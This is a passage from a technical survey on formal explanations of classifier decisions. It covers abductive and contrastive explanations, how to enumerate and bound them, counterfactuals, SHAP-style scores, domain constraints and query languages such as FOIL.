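5. The search ends when no combination satisfies all the clauses.

The clauses rule out every combination that a known explanation already settles, so each round finds a new explanation. One possible run on the running example is as follows:

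| Round | Proposed free features | Input in c2 | Explanation found | New clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | abductive {x1, x3} | x1 or x3 is free |
| 2 | x1 | none | abductive {x2, x3} | x2 or x3 is free |
| 3 | x1, x2 | (0, 4, 3) | contrastive {x1, x2} | x1 or x2 is fixed |
| 4 | x3 | none | abductive {x1, x2} | x1 or x2 is free |
| 5 | x1, x3 | (0, 1, 0) | contrastive {x1, x3} | x1 or x3 is fixed |
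| 6 | x2, x3 | (1, 4, 0) | contrastive {x2, x3} | x2 or x3 is fixed |
| 7 | no combination left | | | |

After round 6, the clauses from the abductive explanations require at least two free features, while those from the contrastive explanations allow at most one. This contradiction proves that the list is complete. Only round 1 needed any growing or shrinking. The algorithm skipped only two of the eight possible combinations, but it skips more as the number of features grows, because one clause can exclude a large share of all combinations.

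Another version always tries fixing a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations found so far. If this set suffices, it is already an abductive explanation, because removing any feature from it would miss a known contrastive explanation. If the solver always chooses the smallest hitting set, the first abductive explanation it finds has minimum size. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) adapts this version to concepts in images, where erasing a concept replaces freeing a feature.

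### How many explanations real decisions have

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* lists every explanation for thousands of decisions by boosted trees, with 50 trees of depth three per class. The table gives averages per decision.

| Data | Decisions | Abductive | Contrastive | Solver calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 5,579 | 9.4 | 11.9 | 88 | 1.4 s |
| Lending | 4,414 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 16 | 0.1 s |
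| Recidivism | 3,696 | 16.4 | 21.1 | 157 | 1.0 s |
| Compas (reoffending) | 778 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 27 | 0.1 s |
| German credit | 1,000 | 59.2 | 66.8 | 748 | 16.9 s |
| Spambase, ten words | 2,344 | 8.1 | 10.6 | 75 | 2.9 s |

When the German model refuses someone credit, the refusal could therefore have about 59 equally valid justifications, but an ordinary explanation tool reports only one. Listing them all took 193 seconds for the slowest decision. Complete lists were practical here because each solver call took at most a few hundredths of a second. For a large neural network, hundreds of calls per decision would take far longer.

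*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) applies the same method to finite automata. An automaton reads a text one character at a time, moves between a finite number of states, and accepts or rejects the text depending on the state it ends in. The features are the positions in the text. The tests covered network traffic, DNA sequences, paths through mazes and randomly generated automata. On average, a decision had 50 abductive explanations and 255 contrastive ones.

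In one maze, a path of 13 moves fails to reach the exit, and this failure has eight abductive explanations. One is the last move alone, because no 13-move path that ends with a step to the right can reach the exit. The other seven each combine two earlier moves.

Runs that finished took about 19 to 24 seconds on average, depending on the version of the algorithm. These averages understate the difficulty because they exclude around 1,000 runs on mazes that reached the ten-minute limit. Starting by finding every position where a single change alters the result usually helped, but not on the mazes.

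An incomplete list can still be useful. In another experiment, *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* examines boosted trees that distinguish real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. The algorithm lists contrastive explanations in order of size, and many of the smallest were single pixels at the edge of the image. The image generator sometimes left grey pixels there, which are rare in images of real digits, and the model had learned to rely on this flaw.

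### How many there can be

No abductive explanation of a decision contains another, so by Sperner's theorem a decision based on m features has at most C(m, ⌊m/2⌋) abductive explanations. This is the number of ways to choose half of the features, rounding down if m is odd.

We can bound the number of minimal explanations by counting the orders in which the m features can be written. An explanation with k features fills the first k places in k!(m − k)! of the m! orders. No order can begin with two different explanations, because the longer would contain the shorter and so would not be minimal. The counts for all the explanations therefore add up to at most m!. Since k!(m − k)! is smallest when k is about half of m, there can be at most C(m, ⌊m/2⌋) explanations. The same bound applies to contrastive explanations.

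The running example reaches this limit, with three explanations for three features. The limit is 1,716 for the heart attack network's 13 features, 184,756 for 20 features, and a 235-digit number for the 784 pixels of a digit image. Most decisions have far fewer explanations. For the ten words of the Spambase data, the limit is 252 abductive explanations, but decisions had 8.1 on average.

Decision trees have few contrastive explanations, and an algorithm can list them quickly. For each leaf with another class, it collects the features whose tests on the path to that leaf exclude the instance. It then discards every set that contains another, and the remaining sets are the contrastive explanations. There is at most one for each leaf with another class.

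*On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) proves that a decision can still have exponentially many abductive explanations, even counting only those of minimum size. For example, a tree might ask a loan applicant up to 20 main questions. After a "yes" it moves on to the next main question, or approves the loan if there are none left. After a "no" it asks one follow-up question, approves the loan if the answer is "yes" and refuses it otherwise.

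For an applicant whose answers are all "yes", the decision changes only if a main answer and its follow-up both become "no". There are 20 such pairs, and each is a contrastive explanation. An abductive explanation contains one feature from each pair, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, abductive explanations. Each has 20 features, so preferring the shortest explanation eliminates none of them.

Such numbers also occur with real data. For one image of a handwritten digit, Audemard and colleagues counted 482,185,073,664 abductive explanations of a decision tree's output. Their method counts explanations without listing them, because listing them at a thousand per second would take about 15 years. Two of the explanations they display differ in many pixels.

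Two valid explanations of one decision may have no feature in common. *ExplAIner* (2026), which presents a query language for explanations, describes a decision tree that outputs 1 if the first n features are all 1 or the last p features are all 1. When every feature is 1, there are exactly two abductive explanations, the first n features and the last p. A contrastive explanation consists of one feature from each group, so there are n × p of them, or 100 if each group has ten features.

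### One formula for all of them

Darwiche's complete reason combines all the abductive explanations in a single formula. In the running example, let A1, A2 and A3 stand for the statements x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and x3 = 3. The complete reason can take either of two forms:

- (A1 and A2) or (A1 and A3) or (A2 and A3);
- (A1 or A2) and (A1 or A3) and (A2 or A3).

Both forms mean that at least two of the three statements are true. The parts of the first form are the formula's prime implicants, which are the abductive explanations. The parts of the second form are its prime implicates, the shortest "or" statements that the formula entails. Darwiche and Ji call these necessary reasons and show that they correspond to the contrastive explanations. If every statement in a necessary reason becomes false, the complete reason becomes false and no abductive explanation of the decision still applies.

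Multiplying out one form to get the other is the same as computing minimal hitting sets, and the result can be much longer than the original. For the loan tree, the second form has 20 parts, each a pair of answers, while the first has over a million parts. The second form is enough to check whether a given set of answers guarantees approval, since the set only has to include one answer from each pair.

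A formula can thus represent a million explanations without listing them, but this does not make it readable. Audemard and colleagues doubt that a person could understand a complete reason with a huge number of alternatives. Finding the shortest explanations can also be hard. For a broad class of complete reasons, Darwiche and Ji can list the shortest contrastive explanations in time polynomial in the size of the list, but finding even one shortest abductive explanation is hard.

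The complete reason of the running example also combines nothing but fixed values, so its coverage by volume is still zero.

### Infinitely many boxes

When explanations give ranges, a single decision can have infinitely many explanations. For example, if x2 is free, the box "x1 ≥ a and x3 ≥ b" is maximal whenever 6a + 5b = 16. The input (a, 4, b) then has S = 0, so lowering either limit would add an input from c2 to the box.

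Every a from 1/6 to 1 gives such a box around the instance, with b = (16 − 6a)/5. For example, a = 0.5 gives "x1 ≥ 0.5 and x3 ≥ 2.6". None of these boxes contains another, because lowering the limit on x1 raises the limit on x3. Sperner's bound does not apply because it limits the number of feature sets, and all these boxes use the same set, {x1, x3}.

The single inequality 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 16 contains all the boxes. It covers 73.3 per cent of the domain, while the boxes together cover only 45.3 per cent. No box includes inputs with x1 below 1/6 or x3 below 2, because any box containing both such an input and the instance would also contain inputs from c2.

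The number of justifications therefore depends on the explanation language. For the decision on (1, 1, 3), the counts are as follows:

| Explanation language | Number of explanations |
|---|---|
| Fixed values | 3 |
| Threshold conditions with every feature cut at 2 | 1 |
| Ranges with any limits | infinitely many |
| The weakest condition on each pair of features | 3 |
| The weakest formula of any kind | 1, the whole class region |

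There are infinitely many boxes because ranges cannot express the trade-off between x1 and x3. A long list of explanations can therefore result from the language they are written in rather than from many separate reasons for the decision.

Changing the language can also change which features an explanation needs. Cuartas Granada and colleagues describe an automaton that rejects the word "ceccd". If a free character can be replaced only by another single character, the "e" in second place is enough to explain the rejection, because no accepted word of five letters has an "e" there. If longer strings can also replace free characters, the "e" alone is no longer enough, because the automaton accepts "abeeee". The "e" and the "c" after it are enough together, because no accepted word contains "ec".

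### Duality when explanations give ranges

Izza and colleagues extend hitting-set duality to inflated explanations. Inflating an explanation changes the values it allows but keeps its set of features, so the same duality holds for the feature sets. This also makes the infinite family of boxes practical to handle, because an algorithm can list the finitely many feature sets and then widen the values for each. In the running example, this gives three boxes, one for each pair of features. The box found for each pair still depends on the order in which the algorithm widens the values.

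A second kind of duality concerns the features' values. Two boxes have no point in common exactly when their ranges for at least one feature do not overlap. This must therefore hold for any box that guarantees c1 and any box that lies entirely in c2. For instance, "x1 ≥ 1/6 and x3 ≥ 3" guarantees c1, while every input with x1 ≤ 0.05, x2 ≥ 3.9 and x3 = 3 belongs to c2. The two ranges for x1 do not overlap.

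Izza and colleagues state this separation for all inflated contrastive explanations, and use it to build one kind of inflated explanation from a complete list of the other. However, a contrastive box needs to contain only one input of another class. The box "x1 < 1 and x2 > 1", with x3 = 3, qualifies before any shrinking because it contains (0, 4, 3), but it also contains (0.5, 2, 3), which lies in the c1 box above. The separation is therefore certain only after the algorithm has shrunk the contrastive box enough. A complete list is impossible when there are infinitely many boxes, so the construction is practical mainly for models with finitely many thresholds, such as tree ensembles.

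### Counterfactuals that give new values

A contrastive explanation names the features to change but not the values to change them to. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, define a counterfactual explanation that supplies these values and guarantees the new class. It has three parts:

- the features to change;
- a witness, which is an input of another class that differs from the instance only in those features and so supplies their new values;
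- the support, which is a set of other features that must keep their present values.

All remaining features may vary freely. In one example, a classifier outputs 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1 or if x3 is 1. For the input (1, 0, 0), it outputs 0. One counterfactual explanation is setting x2 to 1 while keeping x1 at 1, which works for any x3. Another is setting x3 to 1, which needs no support because it works for any x1 and x2.

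The sets of features to change are exactly the contrastive explanations, so the enumeration algorithm finds all of them too. To compute the support, Ignatiev and colleagues take a contrastive explanation Y with a witness y and find an abductive explanation for the class of y. The support consists of the features in this abductive explanation that are not in Y.

This works because every abductive explanation Z of the witness's class contains all of Y. Combining the witness's values for the features in Z with the original instance's values for the rest gives an input with the witness's class, because Z guarantees that class. This input differs from the original instance only in features that belong to both Y and Z. If Z left out part of Y, changing only some of the features in Y would already alter the decision, so Y would not be minimal.

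An older account of counterfactuals, due to the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, considers all the closest possible worlds in which a supposition is true. For a classifier, the worlds are inputs, and the distance between two inputs can be the number of features in which they differ. An explanation of this kind must cover all the inputs of another class that are closest to the instance. In experiments on boosted trees, Ignatiev and colleagues found up to 17,697 groups of such inputs for a single decision, and the search did not finish within five minutes for 428 of 3,755 decisions. In the running example, infinitely many inputs in c2 are equally close to the instance, each differing from it in two features, and no input in c2 is closer.

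The new method explained all 3,755 decisions, both for the boosted trees and for small ReLU networks trained on the same 21 datasets. It took an average of 2.1 seconds for the trees and 0.3 seconds for the networks. The explanations changed about two features on average, and more than half changed only one. But the support was much larger, averaging 8.2 features for the trees and 20.6 for the networks, so someone who follows the advice must keep many other features as they are.

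Ignatiev and colleagues also checked the output of DiCE, a popular tool that suggests one altered input without a guarantee for any others. They computed an abductive explanation for each suggested input. For 23 per cent of the suggestions for the trees and 9 per cent of those for the networks, the explanation left out at least one feature that DiCE had changed, so DiCE did not need to change it.

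For the networks, about 22 per cent of the counterfactual explanations covered only the witness. Choosing a witness further from the decision boundary cut this to about 12 per cent. In the running example, no choice of witness helps, because every c2 decision depends on all three features. With the witness (1, 4, 0), the explanation is "set x2 to 4 and x3 to 0, and keep x1 at 1", which describes a single point. If the support could give a range, the explanation could allow any x1 below 8/3 with the same x2 and x3.

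## Choosing among valid justifications and summarising them

A formal guarantee rules out false explanations, but it doesn't stop whoever reports the decision from choosing the most convenient valid one. Suppose a bank's model refuses every applicant who has missed two payments, and also every applicant over 70. If a 72-year-old has missed two payments, the refusal has two abductive explanations, each with a single feature. The bank can truthfully report only the missed payments, and the applicant won't learn that paying on time would have made no difference.

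One decision can have many valid justifications. On the German credit data, boosted trees had about 59 abductive explanations per decision. Cuartas Granada and colleagues treat choosing which one to show as an open challenge. They mention two answers, showing one of minimum size or computing a summary that reflects them all.

### What an explanation can leave out

A feature is necessary if every abductive explanation of the decision contains it, and relevant if at least one does. Whoever picks the explanation can therefore omit any feature that is not necessary and cite any that is relevant. In the running example, no feature is necessary and all three are relevant. An explanation of the c1 decision can omit any one of the features, but not two.

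An explanation can omit a feature if the other features, fixed at the instance's values, still guarantee the class. Testing this takes a single solver check, whether for one feature or a group. For example, an auditor could let age, gender and postcode all vary to learn whether the bank could have justified its decision without mentioning any of them.

Finding out whether a feature is relevant is much harder for most models, because the search has to cover many sets. *ExplAIner* simplifies the search a little by looking for any sufficient set that contains the feature and is no longer sufficient when the feature is removed. The set may also include superfluous features, but shrinking it to an abductive explanation never removes the feature in question, because no subset without that feature is sufficient.

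Contrastive explanations leave less room for selection. By hitting-set duality, each one shares a feature with every abductive explanation, so it cannot leave any of those justifications out entirely. The 72-year-old has only one contrastive explanation, age and missed payments together, which shows that both would have to change for the decision to change. Selection is still possible when there are several contrastive explanations. In the running example, {x1, x2} shares a feature with each of the three abductive explanations but leaves out x3.

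### Criteria for choosing one

The simplest rule is to show an explanation with the fewest features. It often leaves ties, as in the running example, where all three explanations have two features.

Users can also state preferences, for example by giving each feature a positive weight and asking for the explanation with the lowest total weight. An applicant might assign low weights to facts that are easy to check or change. To support this, the enumeration algorithm based on hitting sets only has to propose the hitting set with the lowest total weight each time, instead of the smallest one.

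If the rule is to show the abductive explanation with the lowest total feature weight, a bank that sets the weights can get any abductive explanation it wants. Suppose it wants to show explanation X. It gives the features in X weights that add up to less than 1 and every other feature a weight of 1. Any other abductive explanation contains at least one feature outside X, because no smaller subset of X is sufficient, so its total is at least 1 and X has the lowest total. Stated preferences protect the applicant only if someone other than the bank sets them, or if the bank commits to them before it sees the decision.

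Explanations can also be compared by the volume of inputs they cover, but for real-valued features this can separate them only after an algorithm has widened their fixed values into ranges. The table compares the three pairs of features in the running example by the lowest score o they guarantee, the largest valid box around the instance, and the weakest condition on the two features that guarantees c1.

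| | {x1, x3} | {x2, x3} | {x1, x2} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lowest score with fixed values | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Coverage of the largest box | 37.5% | 31.3% | 28.1% |
| Coverage of the weakest condition | 73.3% | 60.0% | 66.7% |

The pair {x1, x3} ranks first on every measure that separates the three pairs. Second place depends on the explanation language, because {x2, x3} has the larger box but {x1, x2} has the wider inequality. A "widest coverage" rule is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the form that explanations may take.

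### Choosing several that differ

Showing two or three explanations makes it harder to hide a feature, provided they are not near-copies of each other. This requires a measure of difference. For two sets of features X and Y, a common one is the Jaccard distance,

- d(X, Y) = 1 − |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|,

which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. Any two explanations of the running example share one feature out of three, so all the distances are 2/3.

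The same formula works for regions if volumes replace the numbers of features. It separates the three inequalities of the running example:

- 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 16 and 3x1 ≥ 2x2 have a distance of 0.30;
- 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 16 and 5x3 ≥ 4x2 have a distance of 0.38;
- 3x1 ≥ 2x2 and 5x3 ≥ 4x2 have a distance of 0.46.

Someone who wants the two most different explanations would choose the last pair, which leaves out the inequality with the widest coverage. This choice does not increase joint coverage, because any two of the three inequalities together cover 82.2 per cent of the domain.

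For feature sets, *ExplAIner* contains a query that finds a second explanation once the first is known. The second explanation is a sufficient set that does not contain the first and has no smaller sufficient set inside it. It may differ from the first in only one feature. The query language can also express a stricter request, for the explanation that shares the fewest features with the first. Repeating such a request builds a varied list one explanation at a time, though not always the most varied list possible.

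For regions of real-valued inputs, there appears to be no algorithm that chooses a set of explanations by how much they differ. Even the distance between two explanations is hard to compute for a network with many features, because it requires the volumes of regions with complicated shapes. Leopardi and colleagues estimated such volumes for single explanations by random sampling, but a search would have to repeat the estimate for every candidate pair.

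### Scores that summarise all explanations

Formal feature attribution summarises the full list of abductive explanations by scoring each feature by the share of explanations that contain it. A necessary feature scores 1 and an irrelevant feature scores 0. In the running example, each feature scores 2/3 because it is in two of the three explanations.

Cuartas Granada and colleagues call this an unbiased measure of influence. It avoids the bias of picking one explanation, but counting every explanation equally is also a choice, and it goes wrong in their own maze example. The last move alone is one of the eight explanations, so it scores 1/8. The other seven each contain two of the 12 earlier moves. That makes 14 places for 12 moves, so at least one earlier move appears twice and scores 1/4 or more. It therefore ranks above the last move, even though only the last move guarantees failure by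 itself.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a different score that avoids this. If we fix the features at the instance's values one at a time, in random order, the fixed features eventually guarantee the decision. A feature's corrected SHAP score is the probability that fixing it completes this guarantee. The scores add up to 1, and a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. In the maze, the last move gets the highest score because fixing it completes the guarantee whenever the features fixed before it have not already done so.

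Shih and colleagues' example of an admitted student shows the difference with fewer features. Work experience and grades were together enough for admission. The other two explanations each combined first application and exam with either work experience or grades.

| Feature | Formal feature attribution | Corrected SHAP score |
|---|---|---|
| Work experience | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Good grades | 2/3 | 1/3 |
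| First application | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Entrance exam passed | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Attribution ranks all four features equally because each appears in two explanations. The corrected score is higher for work experience and grades, which together form an explanation without the other two features.

The corrected score and the ordinary SHAP score are Shapley values of different games. Ordinary SHAP measures how much fixing a feature changes the model's average output. The corrected version replaces the average with a test that gives 1 if the fixed features guarantee the decision and 0 if they don't. Létoffé and colleagues motivate the change with a model that has two yes-or-no features, x1 and x2. It outputs 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it outputs 3/2 if x2 = 1 and −1/2 if x2 = 0. For the input (1, 1), fixing x1 guarantees the output, yet the ordinary SHAP score of x1 is 0 and that of x2 is 0.25. The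 score of x1 is 0 because fixing x1 first raises the average from 3/4 to 1, while fixing it after x2 lowers the average from 5/4 to 1, and the two effects cancel. Létoffé and colleagues also construct similar cases with real-valued features and continuous outputs.

They call a score misleading whenever it contradicts relevance, which assumes that importance means taking part in a guarantee. A score of zero for the one feature that determines the output is hard to defend under any definition of importance. But ordinary SHAP scores also contain information that the corrected ones lack. In the running example, with class c1 counted as 1, class c2 as 0 and inputs spread evenly over the domain, the exact SHAP scores are −0.019 for x1, 0.050 for x2 and 0.058 for x3. The score of x1 is negative because its value, 1, is low, and low values of x1 make c1 less likely. The corrected score is 1/3 for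 every feature, so it doesn't show that x1 has the opposite effect from x2 and x3.

Létoffé and colleagues also measured how far the two kinds of score disagree in practice. They compared the SHAP tool with nuSHAP, which estimates corrected scores, on 50 decisions from each of ten tabular datasets and 20 from MNIST. Both tools used the same sampled inputs, so nuSHAP tested guarantees only on those samples. They measured agreement with rank-biased overlap on the five top-ranked features, putting most of the weight on the first few.

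The mean overlap ranged from 0.84 on the iris data to 0.0 on MNIST. Because of the weighting, identical top-five rankings score 0.97. The overlap is at least 0.69 if the first feature agrees and at most 0.47 if it differs. On the Adult income data, the mean was 0.31 or 0.37, depending on whether the SHAP ranking accounted for sign, so the two tools agreed on the most important feature for at most slightly more than half of the people. On MNIST, no image scored above 0.06, so they never agreed on the most important pixel.

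The paper's conclusion of "essentially no correlation" is too strong for the iris data, where even identical rankings would have scored only 0.94 because there are four features. Ties may also explain part of the disagreement elsewhere, since features with the same corrected score, as in the running example, are ranked in arbitrary order. Still, anyone who uses the top of a SHAP ranking to find the features that guarantee a decision will often pick the wrong ones.

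No score of this kind shows which features work together. Suppose one decision based on four features has the explanations {a, b} and {c, d}, and another has {a, c} and {b, d}. In both cases every feature has an attribution of 1/2 and a corrected SHAP score of 1/4, but a and b together guarantee only the first decision. Someone who wants to know which facts would be enough to get a loan needs the explanations themselves, or the complete reason that combines them.

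### Using known constraints between features

Some explanations are longer than necessary because they account for inputs that cannot exist. Gorji and Rubin (2022), in *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints*, give the example of two drugs that doctors never prescribe together. Without this constraint, a solver may return "drug A and not drug B" as a reason, when "drug A" would be enough.

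Their remedy is to leave the classifier undefined on impossible inputs, so that an explanation has to hold only for the possible ones. For yes-or-no features, this amounts to explaining the formula "if the input is possible, the class is c" with the usual algorithms. Explaining "the input is possible and the class is c" instead can make explanations longer, because they must also guarantee that the input is possible. Gorji and Rubin prove that, with the first formula, every explanation found without the constraints contains or equals one found with them.

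In the running example, suppose experts know that x2 never exceeds x1 by more than 2. Adding x2 ≤ x1 + 2 to the solver's domain rules out the input (0, 4, 3), which had shown that x3 = 3 was not enough. With x3 = 3, the score S = 6x1 − 4x2 + 15 is now at least 2x1 + 7, so x3 alone guarantees c1. The pair {x1, x2} still guarantees c1, but neither feature is enough alone, because (1, 3, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are possible inputs in c2. The three explanations are therefore reduced to two, {x3} and {x1, x2}. The corrected SHAP score of x3 rises from 1/3 to 2/3 and the other two fall to 1/6, while formal feature attribution still gives each feature 1/2.

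Constraints can also increase the number of explanations. In a case from *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints*, applied here to 21 yes-or-no features, the classifier outputs the last feature, and a constraint makes that feature true exactly when at least 10 of the other 20 are true. For an input where every feature is true, the last feature is the only abductive explanation if the solver ignores the constraint. If the solver considers only inputs that satisfy the constraint, any 10 of the other 20 features also guarantee the output. This adds 184,756 explanations, which are all correct but describe the constraint more than the classifier.

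The paper's solution is to discard an explanation if another one covers all the same possible inputs and more. Here "the last feature is true" covers every input the others cover, so it is the only explanation left.

A smaller example has two features, being a woman and being pregnant, and a classifier that outputs 1 for anyone who is a woman or pregnant. For a pregnant woman there are two abductive explanations, "woman" and "pregnant". Given the constraint that only women can be pregnant, "woman" covers everyone that "pregnant" covers, as well as women who are not pregnant, so only "woman" is kept. Otherwise, an organisation could choose the more convenient explanation and cite pregnancy for a decision that it applies to all women.

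When two explanations cover the same possible inputs, the strictest version of the method keeps just one of them. It is the only one of the paper's explanation types defined on the whole feature space that meets all seven formal requirements, which include having no redundant features and no two equivalent explanations.

Checking that no other explanation covers more is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, whereas checking that an explanation is valid is coNP-complete. The paper therefore also offers a version that tests explanations only on a dataset. This version runs in polynomial time and works for any model, but its explanations can contradict each other. For example, from a dataset of animals, it might explain that a mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young with milk, and that an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs. These explanations conflict for a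 platypus, which does both.

All of this relies on the constraints being true. A false constraint rules out counterexamples that do occur, so the explanation guarantees less than it appears to. For example, the constraint "doctors never prescribe A with B" may hold in all of a hospital's records and still fail for the next patient.

### Query languages for explanations

A user may want the shortest explanation, one without a certain feature, or one that two applicants share. With a query language, the user describes the explanation they want and a general procedure searches for it, as with records in a database. This avoids having to write a separate algorithm for each request.

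FOIL, an early language of this kind, is first-order logic over the model. Its variables stand for lists of fixed feature values, and it has two basic relations. The first holds when one list contains another, and the second holds when a list is a complete input with output 1. Combined with "for all" and "there exists", these relations can express that a list guarantees the output and that no smaller part of it does, which defines an abductive explanation.

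FOIL cannot express that an explanation has the minimum size. *ExplAIner* proves this with the tree from its earlier example, where an input of all 1s has two explanations, the block of the first n features and the block of the last p. The second block has minimum size if p = n, but not if p = n + 1, because the first block is then shorter. A formula for "minimum size" would have to be true in the first case and false in the second.

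The proof treats the evaluation of a formula as a game. A formula with quantifiers nested k deep can distinguish two models only if a player called the spoiler can expose a difference in k rounds. In each round the spoiler picks a list of fixed values in either model, and an opponent, the duplicator, answers with a list in the other. Each list splits a block of features into at most three parts: those fixed at 1, those fixed at 0 and those left open. The duplicator matches the sizes of small parts exactly, but only has to keep large parts large. If the blocks have at least 3ᵏ features, k rounds cannot reveal that one block has an extra feature. Each formula has a fixed depth k, so it fails to distinguish the models once the blocks are large enough.

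Evaluating FOIL also takes too much computation. For each level of the polynomial hierarchy, some FOIL formula is at least as hard to check as the problems in that level, even on decision trees.

The new language adds a relation that compares how many features two lists fix, which makes minimum size easy to express. It also adds direct tests for whether a list guarantees output 1 or output 0. To limit the computation needed, it restricts how formulas may alternate between "for all" and "there exists". A fixed number of solver calls is then enough to check whether a given explanation satisfies a given query, as long as the two tests take polynomial time on the model. The tests take polynomial time on decision trees, but not on ReLU networks unless P = NP.

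Finding an explanation can be harder than checking a proposed one, so the paper defines a smaller language, Opt-FOIL, for searches. An Opt-FOIL query consists of a condition and an order of preference. The procedure finds any list that meets the condition, uses the solver to look for another that is preferred to it, and repeats this until none exists. The paper proves that the number of rounds is at most polynomial in the number of features.

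One of the paper's example preferences is an order that ignores a chosen feature, such as gender, when it compares explanations. This does not keep gender out of the result. In the running example with x1 ignored, the order treats {x1, x2} as {x2} and {x1, x3} as {x3}, and prefers both to {x2, x3}. The query therefore rejects {x2, x3}, the only explanation that does not mention x1. Including the ignored feature does not count against an explanation, so the order favours explanations that use it. Someone who wants an explanation without gender has to say so in the condition.

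The performance measurements come from an earlier version for decision trees. In *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2023) translated queries into propositional formulas for a standard solver. The solver answered within seconds on trees with thousands of nodes and hundreds of features. They trained these trees on random inputs with random labels so that they could set the tree size freely. The solving time depended strongly on tree size for some queries, such as an abductive explanation, and mainly on the number of features for others.

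The implementation covers only part of the language. Comparisons between lists of values take polynomial time in theory, but the general algorithm has such large constant factors that Arenas and colleagues wrote separate translations for the common comparisons. A query that needs any other comparison will not run.

They also applied several queries to trees with 500 leaves that recognise black-and-white handwritten digits. A minimum-size explanation for a 1 consisted mainly of a slanted stripe of white pixels with black pixels around it, which looks sensible. But the smallest change that altered the output for a 3 was a single added white pixel, and the largest change that kept the output for an 8 inverted every pixel. A user who had asked only for minimum-size explanations could have trusted such trees too much.

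Both versions of the language accept only yes-or-no features and two classes. The running example would need thresholds before anyone could query it.

### What is known about readers

The criteria in this section rest mostly on assumptions about readers. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* justifies short explanations by the limits of human cognition, and Létoffé and colleagues compare only the top five features for a similar reason. These limits are well established in psychology, but they do not show whether one explanation with four features, two explanations with two features each, or a score for each feature helps a reader most.

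No published experiment appears to have compared how well people understand a decision when given one formal explanation or several. The 72-year-old loan applicant would benefit from a second explanation, but a reader of the three explanations in the running example might conclude that the model needs all three pairs to hold, or that the explanations contradict each other. Asking people which version they prefer would not be enough, because a single short reason may feel more satisfying but leave them worse informed. A better test would ask them to predict the model's decision after one feature changes, or to identify a feature, such as age, that could have decided the case alone.
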